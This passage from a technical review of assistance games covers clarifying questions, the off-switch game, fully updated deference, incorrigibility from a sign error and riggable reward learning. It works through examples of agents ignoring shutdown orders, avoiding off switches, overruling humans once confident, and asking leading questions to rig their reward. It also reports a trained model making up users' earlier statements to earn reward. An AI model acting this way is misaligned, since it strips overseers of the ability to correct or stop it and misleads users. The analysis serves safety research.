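| | Robot's own inference was right | Robot's own inference was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 1 | −1 |
| Asks first | −c | 1 − c |

Here c is the penalty for asking a question. If the robot's inference has a probability p of being wrong, acting is worth 1 − 2p on average and asking is worth p − c, so asking is better when p is greater than (1 + c)/3. Even with no penalty, the robot would gain by asking only when it had more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. This is because an unnecessary question never earns the 1 point for successful help, although the person still gets the help.

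Robots that could ask questions generally understood people's intentions and needs better than robots that couldn't. The robot trained by reinforcement learning often asked many questions at first and fewer later. One given a few examples in its prompt also identified specific tasks well, but asked the most questions.

He and colleagues summarise performance as accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60. One that is right 80% of the time and asks a question every second step scores 0.8 / 1.5, or 0.53. The measure effectively treats every question as an extra step in which the robot gives no help. That is too harsh if a question takes a few seconds and a mistake spoils a meal. The researchers acknowledge that it penalises every question equally.

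### A large assistance game without words

Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. It learns what the person wants only from what they build and remove, and never asks a question in words. It is still an important test because it solves an assistance game with far more possible goals than earlier work had attempted.

Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Both the person and the assistant can move around and place or break blocks in a grid of 1,100 positions. Each action that brings the building closer to the blueprint earns 1 point, and each that takes it further away loses 1.

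The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learned to build almost nothing. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points. The shared reward also depended on the human's actions, so the assistant had trouble telling which of its own actions had helped. Rewarding only the assistant's own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

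AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network makes four predictions:

- which type of block belongs in each position
- what the person will do next
- which actions by the assistant look promising
- how much reward will follow from the current situation

A search procedure then explores possible futures by picking an action for the assistant, sampling a likely human response, and estimating the reward from the predicted blueprint. If the network is 80% sure that a stone block belongs in an empty position, placing one is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At 50% the expected gain is zero, so the assistant may do better to wait. The predictions change after each imagined human action, so the search can account for what the assistant might learn by waiting. The search mattered mainly during training. Afterwards, the network did just as well without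 it.

Working with a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. The comparison assistant, which first learned to predict a builder's actions and then to imitate an expert human helper, built about 3%.

Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper, in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The comparison between the two assistants was somewhat uneven because the imitating one learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help.

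Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The correction gave it the same information as an answer to a question about how high the walls should be, but only after it had done some of the work wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots the same way. Messages would be actions in the game, one language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions in words.

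### What simulated users leave out

An assistant trained with simulated people may learn habits that don't suit real ones. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated people to measure how much the choice matters. Two tried to earn as much reward as possible. After three minutes of building alone, they had finished about 80% of the house, compared with 25% for real people. Assistants trained with these two performed worst when paired with the other simulated people. Simulated people that only imitated recordings of real people built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with simulated people that combined imitation with planning and built at close to human speed.

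The simulated users in the questioning experiments are mostly language models given instructions, and their answers are often unrealistically good. In He and colleagues' simulated household, people always reveal their true intention or need when asked. The researchers cite evidence that the simulated people's routines resemble those of real people, but this doesn't guarantee that their answers are realistic.

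Patience is also hard to simulate. Pranav M R and colleagues simulated impatient users whose chance of stopping by question b, out of a maximum of B, was (b/B)^1.5. With a maximum of 15 questions, only 9% of these users would stop within three questions. In the study with real people, which had the same maximum, at least half of the rounds ended within three questions. Participants had often written detailed requests, which may have left less to ask about.

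The formula also doesn't account for how good the questions are, but real people answered fewer questions when the assistant asked better ones. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough. Training the assistant with impatient users brought no clear benefit, even when it was tested with impatient users.

A simulated user can also be too agreeable. Bose and colleagues found that when the simulated user was cooperative and elaborated on each answer, the model trained by reinforcement learning made up things the user had supposedly said earlier. The simulated user accepted these statements, and the model was rewarded. A real person might object, but training only with agreeable users doesn't prepare a model for that. The researchers ran their main tests with users who gave minimal answers instead.

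Even a good simulated user introduces errors into the results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people check their simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer, and the people agreed with 72 of 89. The people also agreed with the automatic grader on 41 of 57 answers. REVOIR still performed well with a less attentive simulated user, but the researchers have not yet tested it with real users.

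Most simulated users also have fixed preferences from the start, while real people may still be deciding what they want when the assistant asks.

### Questions from agents in everyday use

In 2026, Anthropic published data on how often its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to a summary of the study posted by CFA UK. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do* reports that Claude asks about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones.

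It makes sense for an agent to ask more on complex tasks if people are less likely to catch its mistakes there. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports less human oversight on complex tasks among developers who use Anthropic's models through its programming interface. Some form of oversight covers 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

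*How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a account of the study by the software company Darwin, reports that 35% of Claude Code's stops are to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. People most often interrupt to provide missing technical context (32% of interruptions). The agent could perhaps have asked for some of that information first.

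These figures measure how often the agent asks, but not whether its questions are worth the interruption. Anthropic could test that by having the agent skip a random sample of its questions on low-risk tasks and comparing the results with those from tasks where it asked.

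## What happens when the agent misreads the human?

An agent uses its model of the human to interpret the human's replies. If that model is wrong, the agent can ask a good question at the right moment and still form a wrong belief about θ. The rest of the game may not reveal the error.

### Why the agent can't check its own human model

The agent sees the human's answers but never θ or the reward, so it can't check its interpretation by comparing what she said with what she wanted. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can't learn how θ relates to the human's behaviour from data within the game, so the designer has to supply that relationship.

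The agent can test part of its model of the human. If she contradicts herself more often than the model predicts, her answers are probably less reliable than the agent assumed. But the agent can't conclude much from consistent answers. Someone who says "recycle them" nine times out of ten may want the papers recycled and slip up occasionally, or she may want them filed and usually misread the question, and the agent would see the same answers either way.

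Milli and Dragan give an example of how a model that predicts people's behaviour better can lead to worse inferences about their goals. People with goal A or goal B choose among three actions. One action reveals goal A, another reveals goal B, and one third of each group takes the remaining, ambiguous action. The agent assumes that both goals are equally common, but in the data goal B is twice as common. With an accurate human model, the agent therefore considers both goals equally likely after the ambiguous action, although two thirds of the people who took it had goal B. With a model that wrongly treats the ambiguous action as twice as likely under goal B, the agent infers the correct proportion, because the model's error cancels the agent's error about how common the goals are.

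### Confident and wrong

The agent with the stack of papers again assigns a 70% probability to the human wanting them filed and 30% to her wanting them recycled. The right act earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. The agent assumes that her answers are right 90% of the time, but she is distracted and the true figure is 60%. She wants the papers filed, but the agent asks twice and she says "recycle them" both times.

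| | If answers are right 90% of the time (agent's assumption) | If answers are right 60% of the time (true figure) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in recycling at the start | 30% | 30% |
| After one "recycle them" | 79% | 39% |
| After two | 97% | 49% |
| Value of one more question | 0 | 1.8 |

The agent now sees no value in a third question, even if asking carried no penalty. If she replied "file them", its belief that she wants the papers recycled would fall only to 79%, so it would recycle them anyway. It recycles them without asking again, expecting to earn 9.4, and loses 10. With the right human model, it would have been almost evenly split between the two options and would have had good reason to ask again.

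If the human's mistakes are independent, the probability of two wrong answers in a row is 16%. If she has misunderstood the wording, she will probably make the same mistake both times, and the probability is closer to 40%. The agent still treats the second answer as independent evidence.

The opposite error is also harmful. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with a wrong model of the human may ignore a valid correction because it judges the correction to be uninformative.

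### "May I go ahead?"

The simplest question an agent can ask is whether it may take its planned action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this question to study when an agent would let a human switch it off.

The agent has a plan that is worth U to the human, while being switched off is worth 0. She knows U, and the agent has only a belief about it. The agent has three options:

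- **Act at once**, bypassing the human. This is worth E[U], the average of U under the agent's belief.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Announce the plan and wait.** A rational human allows the plan if U is positive and switches the agent off if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

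E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. Good's theorem applies here again, with the human's decision whether to use the off switch serving as the answer.

Suppose the agent proposes to file the papers, and if the human switches it off, the papers stay on the desk. Acting at once is worth 4, as before. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human switches the agent off when filing would be a mistake. The gain from waiting is 3, half the gain from a perfect answer when the agent could respond by recycling the papers.

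The argument requires that the human's decision depend on U. If the agent treats her decision as a random event, like a power cut, waiting can't beat the better of acting and stopping. An agent that takes its reward function for granted is in this position, because it learns nothing about its goal from being shut down and is only prevented from achieving it.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

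Real people sometimes press the wrong button. Let p be the agent's probability that filing is right, and e the probability that the human makes the wrong decision. Acting at once is worth 20p − 10, and waiting is worth 10p − 10e.

| Agent's confidence in its plan | Act at once | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
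| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Waiting is better than acting only while the agent's chance of being wrong, 1 − p, is greater than e, the human's chance of being wrong. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) likewise reduces the game to two probabilities, one for the agent's preference between its options and one for the human's rationality.

A real person is less likely to err when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this and assume that the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting then beats the best alternative by

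σ² × (how steeply her chance of saying yes rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the agent's best guess)

The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow U. The second is the loss the agent would expect if she overruled it as often but at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

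Sometimes the agent is right not to wait for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool by herself. It would be irresponsible to show her an off switch, because the car has good information about what it should do and she doesn't.

A designer might try to preserve deference by making the agent less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, this gave the agent a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

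### The agent that has learned enough

An agent that is uncertain about what the human wants has a reason to defer to her, but its uncertainty shrinks as it learns. Once it has learned all it can from her, it may have no reason left to obey her. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

In the filing example, a single answer can lead the agent to overrule the human. The agent starts out 70% confident that it should file the papers, and asks her whether to. She says yes, and the agent believes she is right 90% of the time, so its confidence rises to 95% and it stops waiting for permission. If she then tells it to stop, its confidence falls back to 70%. Filing is still worth 4 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the agent carries on.

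*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. A human who knows θ gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot infers θ from them and decides each time whether to obey. If its estimate of θ converges on the truth, it eventually obeys only when the order is the best available. The ideal robot obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake.

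Milli and colleagues see this as an argument for some disobedience. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the human's decisions, while one that has learned θ can correct her mistakes. The more mistakes she tends to make, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, although it also learns more slowly from her orders. On this view, a robot that really knows θ does no harm by refusing a bad order.

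Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also reply that an agent that knows exactly what the human values may still have reason to let her stop it. She may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the auditors are coming tomorrow.

Neither reply helps if the agent's confidence is misplaced. The agent cannot tell whether it has learned the true θ or settled on a false one, and the off switch matters most when it has settled on a false one. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) confirm that the agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. Their agent learns from comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto, and then decides whether to try a new recipe at once or let the human decide. Their model allows for a fallible human but assumes the agent knows how fallible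 the human is.

The original result also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable its off switch, use that source to learn about U, and then decide whether to go ahead. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the agent's access to information as a third condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

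### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a simple programming mistake can remove an agent's reason to obey. In the paper's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ and recommends an action.

In 10% of cases, the agent's code contains a sign error, so it computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the human recommends. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. Averaged over all cases, this is a loss of 2.5, which is more than she can gain from all the other cases together.

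An off switch should help, since the human could stop the agent after it has chosen the risky action but before it does any damage. Carey tries several designs.

| Design | What the faulty agent does | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey the shutdown order | Ignores the order, because it expects a high reward | She still loses on average |
| Fixed code makes it obey | Shuts down | She can earn 0.9 on average |
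| Fixed code, but the agent can take a route where the switch doesn't work | Takes that route | She loses on average again |
| The agent also earns a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | A working agent shuts down too, so she earns nothing |
| The agent earns as much for shutting down as for continuing | Avoids the switch if that brings even a tiny benefit | Depends on small details |

The last design is meant to make the agent indifferent to being switched off. It works if avoiding the switch would leave the agent slightly worse off. But the agent might find a use for the parts the switch is made from, which would give it a reason to avoid the switch.

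The earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume that the agent's belief about θ is correct given the evidence. The faulty agent has the right prior over θ but the wrong formula for turning θ into reward. It has no doubt about the formula, so more answers about θ can't correct the error. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same trouble. An agent could avoid such errors by being uncertain about everything that might matter, but no computer could carry out the full calculation. Designers would have to use shortcuts, any of which might contain an error.

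Carey concludes that the off switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being correct. He proposes a small, simple module that programmers can verify thoroughly and that overrides the agent when someone orders a shutdown. The agent must have no reason to remove or evade the module, and ideally a slight reason to keep it. He considers this feasible within the CIRL framework but doesn't provide a design.

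### Designing for a wrong model

Milli and colleagues also studied robots with the wrong model, and they recommend erring on the side of obedience. In their simulations, the reward is a weighted sum of ten features of an action, with weights θ. A robot that also considers irrelevant features obeys more than it should, but still eventually does better than one that always obeys. A robot that overlooks features the human cares about obeys too little and can do worse than one that always obeys.

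For example, a cook might order a robot to add a medium amount of salt. If the robot's reward formula allows only for "more salt is better" or "less salt is better", no value of θ makes a medium amount the best choice, so the robot will never follow the order, however often the cook repeats it.

The researchers found that a simpler way of inferring θ can be safer than the ideal one. The simpler robot ignores its prior and picks the θ that makes the orders so far most likely. It has two properties that the ideal Bayesian robot lacks. It obeys the first order if any robot that infers θ would, and having the wrong rationality parameter doesn't change its actions, because changing that parameter only rescales its estimate of θ and leaves the ranking of actions the same.

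They also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. With the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it is often no, the robot assumes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were missing.

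Carey describes an agent that would pass such a test and still go wrong because it records a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial period the human always orders the good action, and the agent predicts her orders perfectly. Afterwards it performs the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, the agent will never shut down again.

Everitt and colleagues suggest an additional safeguard in which the agent plans as if nobody will ever change its learning procedure. The agent then has no reason to prevent such a change. If its inferences cause trouble, the user can replace the procedure with one that outputs the current reward function, and then correct that function directly. The argument assumes that the procedure affects the world only through the agent's actions.

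### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch result also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the agent knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

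| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the agent always asks permission, the human can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The pair then earns 1 on average. They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This raises the pair's average to 1.75.

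If the agent could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed, or if the human already knows all of it. If the agent knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, some obvious ways to make the agent defer more often can have the opposite effect. These include giving the human more information, giving the agent less, and adding a channel that carries only limited messages. This can happen even though the model attaches no penalty to asking. If the penalty for asking exceeded the benefit of the human's decision, the agent would have another reason not to ask.

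Some recent proposals make deference a goal in itself, so it doesn't depend on uncertainty about θ. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of reward functions that guarantee deference in a one-step version of Garber and colleagues' game, then extends the result to several steps. The off switch counts as working only if an agent that waits and is told to stop is actually shut down. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this method as lexicographic, meaning that it ranks goals in strict order, so no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. *The Oversight Game* also doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences, and it addresses when people should use their limited capacity for oversight.

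*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) stays closer to the original approach. It treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game in which the agent can also block or cause its own shutdown. A good solution should prevent both and still leave the agent useful.

A guarantee based on ranked goals avoids the problem of fully updated deference, because learning θ doesn't change the ranking. Carey's problem remains, because the designer still has to define shutdown correctly and the agent has to recognise it.

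### Should the agent expect to be taught?

The theory of assistance games describes the best pair of policies, but designers control only the agent's. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, object that nobody can prescribe exactly how users should interact with an agent. An efficient solution might have the human transmit θ in an agreed code, after which both parties would optimise the known reward. But if she could state her reward function that way, she could give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning system and wouldn't need the game. They add that the game requires designers to specify a prior over reward functions instead of a reward function.

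The objection is serious for the optimal policy pair, but less so for the game as a description of the problem. Leike and colleagues themselves credit the game with showing that an agent can optimise a reward it never observes. But a working agent needs a model of the human that fits what people actually do, and researchers disagree about whether the agent should expect people to teach it.

Milli and Dragan argue that it is risky for an agent to expect people to teach it. In their example, an agent watches someone walk to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the agent initially considers it equally likely that the grass is allowed or forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal agent, which assumes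 she isn't teaching, becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden. A pragmatic agent, which assumes she is teaching, becomes certain. If she was just walking, the pragmatic agent's certainty is unjustified.

They prove that, in every game with a shared reward, a pragmatic agent paired with a human who isn't teaching never does better than a literal agent paired with a human who is. The literal agent is the best partner for a human who isn't teaching, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't help. If the human starts teaching the literal agent, the pair does at least as well as before. Once the human is teaching, the best partner is a pragmatic agent.

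They then tested both agents on data from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. The literal agent inferred the reward at least as well as the pragmatic agent, even from people who were trying to teach, although the difference for that group wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people teach inconsistently, and the teaching model described only 70% of that group better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mix of people, the pragmatic agent's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal agent's hardly changed. That explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the pragmatic agent a model that predicted their behaviour better didn't help.

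Lazarski and Fisac reply that the human's control over the outcome matters as well as accuracy. They argue that a pragmatic agent gives her more control because it responds more strongly to what she does, whether or not its model of her is right. A literal agent with a strong prior can be impossible to redirect because of the inference ceiling.

Their block-building task shows that both sides have a point. Suppose the agent gives the wide shape a prior of 20%, and that this is accurate. As before, a literal agent then builds the tall shape whatever the human does, while a pragmatic agent takes a side block as a request for the wide shape. A fully rational human who isn't teaching sends that signal by accident half the time when she wants the tall shape. The chances of getting the right shape are:

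| | Human isn't teaching | Human is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal agent | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic agent | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic agent does worst when it misjudges the human, as Milli and Dragan's theorem predicts. But it is also the only agent that can build the wide shape, and someone who gets the wrong shape from it can learn to put her block on top next time. The greater control is therefore useful only to a person who learns which action signals which shape. Lazarski and Fisac's simulations don't show how quickly people would learn this, or how many wrong shapes they would accept first.

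## When does the agent gain by influencing the human's answers?

An agent that asks a question also chooses the wording, which can change the answer. If the agent's reward depends on what the human says, it may get more reward by steering her towards an answer that is easy to satisfy. If the reward depends on what she really wants, steering usually reduces the agent's reward, because a steered answer is poor evidence of what she wants.

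### Three agents and one question

A user asks an agent to write up some research. There is a 20% chance that she wants a one-page summary, which would be worth 10 to her, and an 80% chance that she wants a full report, which would be worth 4. The wrong document would be worth nothing to her.

The agent can ask a neutral question, such as "Would you like a summary or a full report?", and the user will answer truthfully. Or it can ask a leading question, such as "Most people prefer a summary, so shall I write one?" Suppose that, whatever they want, 90% of users reply "summary" to the leading question and the rest reply "full report". Three agents that differ only in their reward or their human model treat the choice between these questions differently.

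| Agent | Expects from the neutral question | Expects from the leading question | Asks | User really gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-scored: earns what the product would be worth if her answer were true | 5.2 | 9.4 | Leading | 2.12 |
| Informed: maximises her true reward and knows the effect of wording | 5.2 | 3.2 | Neutral | 5.2 |
| Credulous: maximises her true reward but takes every answer as truthful | 5.2 | 5.2 | Either | 5.2 or 2.12 |

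The answer-scored agent expects a reward of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 from the neutral question and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 from the leading question, so it asks the leading question. The user mostly receives summaries she didn't want, and her real expected reward is 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.12. If the agent had written the full report without asking, her expected reward would have been higher, at 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

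The informed agent knows that both kinds of user are equally likely to answer "summary" after a leading question. The answer therefore leaves the agent's belief at 20%, and its best option is to write the full report, which is worth 3.2. The value of information is 2 for the neutral question and zero for the leading one.

The credulous agent assumes that answers depend only on what people want, so it predicts that 20% of users will say "summary" to either question. It therefore has no reason to prefer or avoid the leading question. If that question is a few words shorter, the agent may choose it for that reason, and the user ends up with the same 2.12 as before.

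A credulous agent can also acquire a motive to ask leading questions. Suppose its designers add a component that learns from experience to predict replies. The component will learn that leading questions produce "summary" 90% of the time. If the agent still takes each reply as truthful, it now expects 9.4 from asking a leading question, so it asks one on purpose. A system assembled from separately trained parts can hold both beliefs, but a consistent Bayesian agent couldn't, because if 20% of users want summaries, truthful answers can't be "summary" 90% of the time.

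The answer-scored agent gains from asking a leading question only because satisfying a request for a summary is worth more than satisfying a request for a report. If each were worth 4, the agent would expect 4 from either question.

### What an agent seeks when it pursues the true reward

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analysed the general class of agents like the informed one. They call a design "direct learning" if the agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats whatever the user provides as evidence about that reward. CIRL is their leading example.

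A grid example illustrates the design. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, but the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. A standard reinforcement learning agent sets both rocks and diamonds to earn reward and collects both. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to her as soon as possible, finds out what she wants, and collects diamonds.

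The general argument comes from tracing the arrows in a causal influence diagram. An agent gains by influencing something only if that thing affects its reward. If a user's answer can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the answer is useful to the agent only as information, so the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues show that this holds under three assumptions, each of which can fail in ordinary conversation.

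One assumption is that the answer affects the world only through what the agent does with it. But other people may hear the answer, and the user may act on it herself. If she replies "summary" in a shared thread, a colleague may cancel the meeting where she was going to present the full report. The agent could then prefer one answer because of these other effects. Many assistance games break this assumption by design, as when Alice's baking both informs the robot and changes the kitchen.

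The analysis also assumes that what the user wants has no direct effect on how the world develops, so her answers carry information only about the reward. But someone who wants a full report is more likely to send extra sources, stay late, and read closely enough to notice errors. An agent can therefore also use her answers to predict what she will do, and it may choose questions for that purpose even when the replies won't help it learn what she wants.

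Finally, the reward must not depend on the answers themselves. In practice it can, because answering takes effort and some answers are embarrassing. If the user would be ashamed to admit that she has no time for a full report, an agent that counts her embarrassment has a reason to steer her away from saying so. The answer-scored agent breaks this assumption completely, since the user's answer determines what counts as success.

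Even when all three assumptions hold, the agent still has a reason to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. The neutral answer in the example is worth only 2, but if the stakes were a thousand times higher, the agent would gain by pressing the user much harder. The reward protects her because it includes how she feels about the pressure, but the agent may still be learning how much she minds.

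The argument also takes the agent's model of the human as given. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual Boltzmann model describes a user who is trying to get the task done, so it doesn't describe answers that the agent has tampered with. An agent that applies this model to every answer, regardless of how it got the answer, is credulous as defined in the table.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

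In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn a reward function while optimising it. They treat the learning process as a rule that turns an episode's complete history into probabilities for the possible reward functions. The agent aims to score well on whichever reward function the rule finally selects. The answer-scored agent fits this description.

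A learning process is riggable if the agent can change which reward function it learns, on average, by changing its policy. In the summary example, the answer-scored agent has a 20% chance of learning "summary" if it asks a neutral question and a 90% chance if it asks a leading one, so its process is riggable. The informed agent's belief in "summary" averages 20% whichever question it asks. After the neutral question, that belief is 100% a fifth of the time and 0% otherwise, and after the leading question it stays at 20%.

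A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world that the agent can't affect determine the reward function, and the agent only finds out about them. In symbols, the process must have the form

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

where the sum runs over the ways the world might be. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Being a successful banker earns 10 and being a successful doctor earns 1.

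| What the parents would say | Type of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both say banker or both say doctor, with even odds | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | The choice of parent can change the career but not the odds |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing a parent |

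An agent can exploit even a process with fixed odds. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half in both cases, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

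Under a riggable process, the best policy can choose an action that is worse under every reward function. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that leaves 10 − 1 = 9 available, compared with 1 after asking the father. Yet asking the mother is the worse action for either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the best policy do so.

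### Using the answer the human would have given

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent is told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. The agent can't affect a function that someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write it in an hour's time, the agent can write its own instead. To prevent this, the agent can be told to maximise what someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. It then gains nothing by tampering with the envelope, because that doesn't change what the person would have written.

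The general method needs a fixed safe policy, chosen in advance. In each possible world, the method works out what would have happened if the agent had followed that policy, and which reward function the original process would then have selected:

P(reward function | world) = Σ P(history | safe policy, world) × P(reward function | history)

In the summary example, the safe policy could be to ask the neutral question. The agent then aims to provide whatever the user would have requested if asked that question. A leading question gets "summary" from 90% of users regardless of how they would have answered the neutral one, so the reply is no evidence of what she would have requested. The agent expects 3.2 from asking the leading question and 5.2 from asking the neutral one, the same as the informed agent.

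Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a small grid. Money was north of the starting square, a stethoscope was south, the father was one step west and the mother was two steps east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and used walking to her as the safe policy. The table shows what each agent learned to do and its true reward.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
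|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money (9.5) | Takes the money at once (9.9) |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money (−0.1) | Takes the stethoscope at once (0.9) |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer (2.45) | Asks the mother (5.0) |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but banking counts as the right career only once the agent hears her say it. In the second, it avoids both parents because, without an answer, the rule divides its reward equally between the two careers, and the agent expects 4.9 from taking the money. An agent can therefore influence what it learns by not asking, and someone who checks only the wording of its questions would not notice.

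Unlike direct learning, the counterfactual method doesn't need the designer to supply a model of the human. The agent must predict what the user would have said, and Everitt and colleagues argue that it can learn to do this from experience if the same process produces the answers in the real and imagined situations.

The main weakness is that the agent accepts whatever the safe policy would have produced. If the user would have misunderstood the neutral question, the agent works towards the wrong product. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may ignore a real update that wouldn't have occurred under the safe policy. Suppose the user reads a draft summary and realises that she needs the full report. If the safe policy stops after the neutral question, she would never have seen a draft under that policy, so the agent disregards her correction.

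Designers would also have to define the process precisely in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who let users correct the agent's goal at any time therefore give up some protection against rigging.

### Influence through what the human sees

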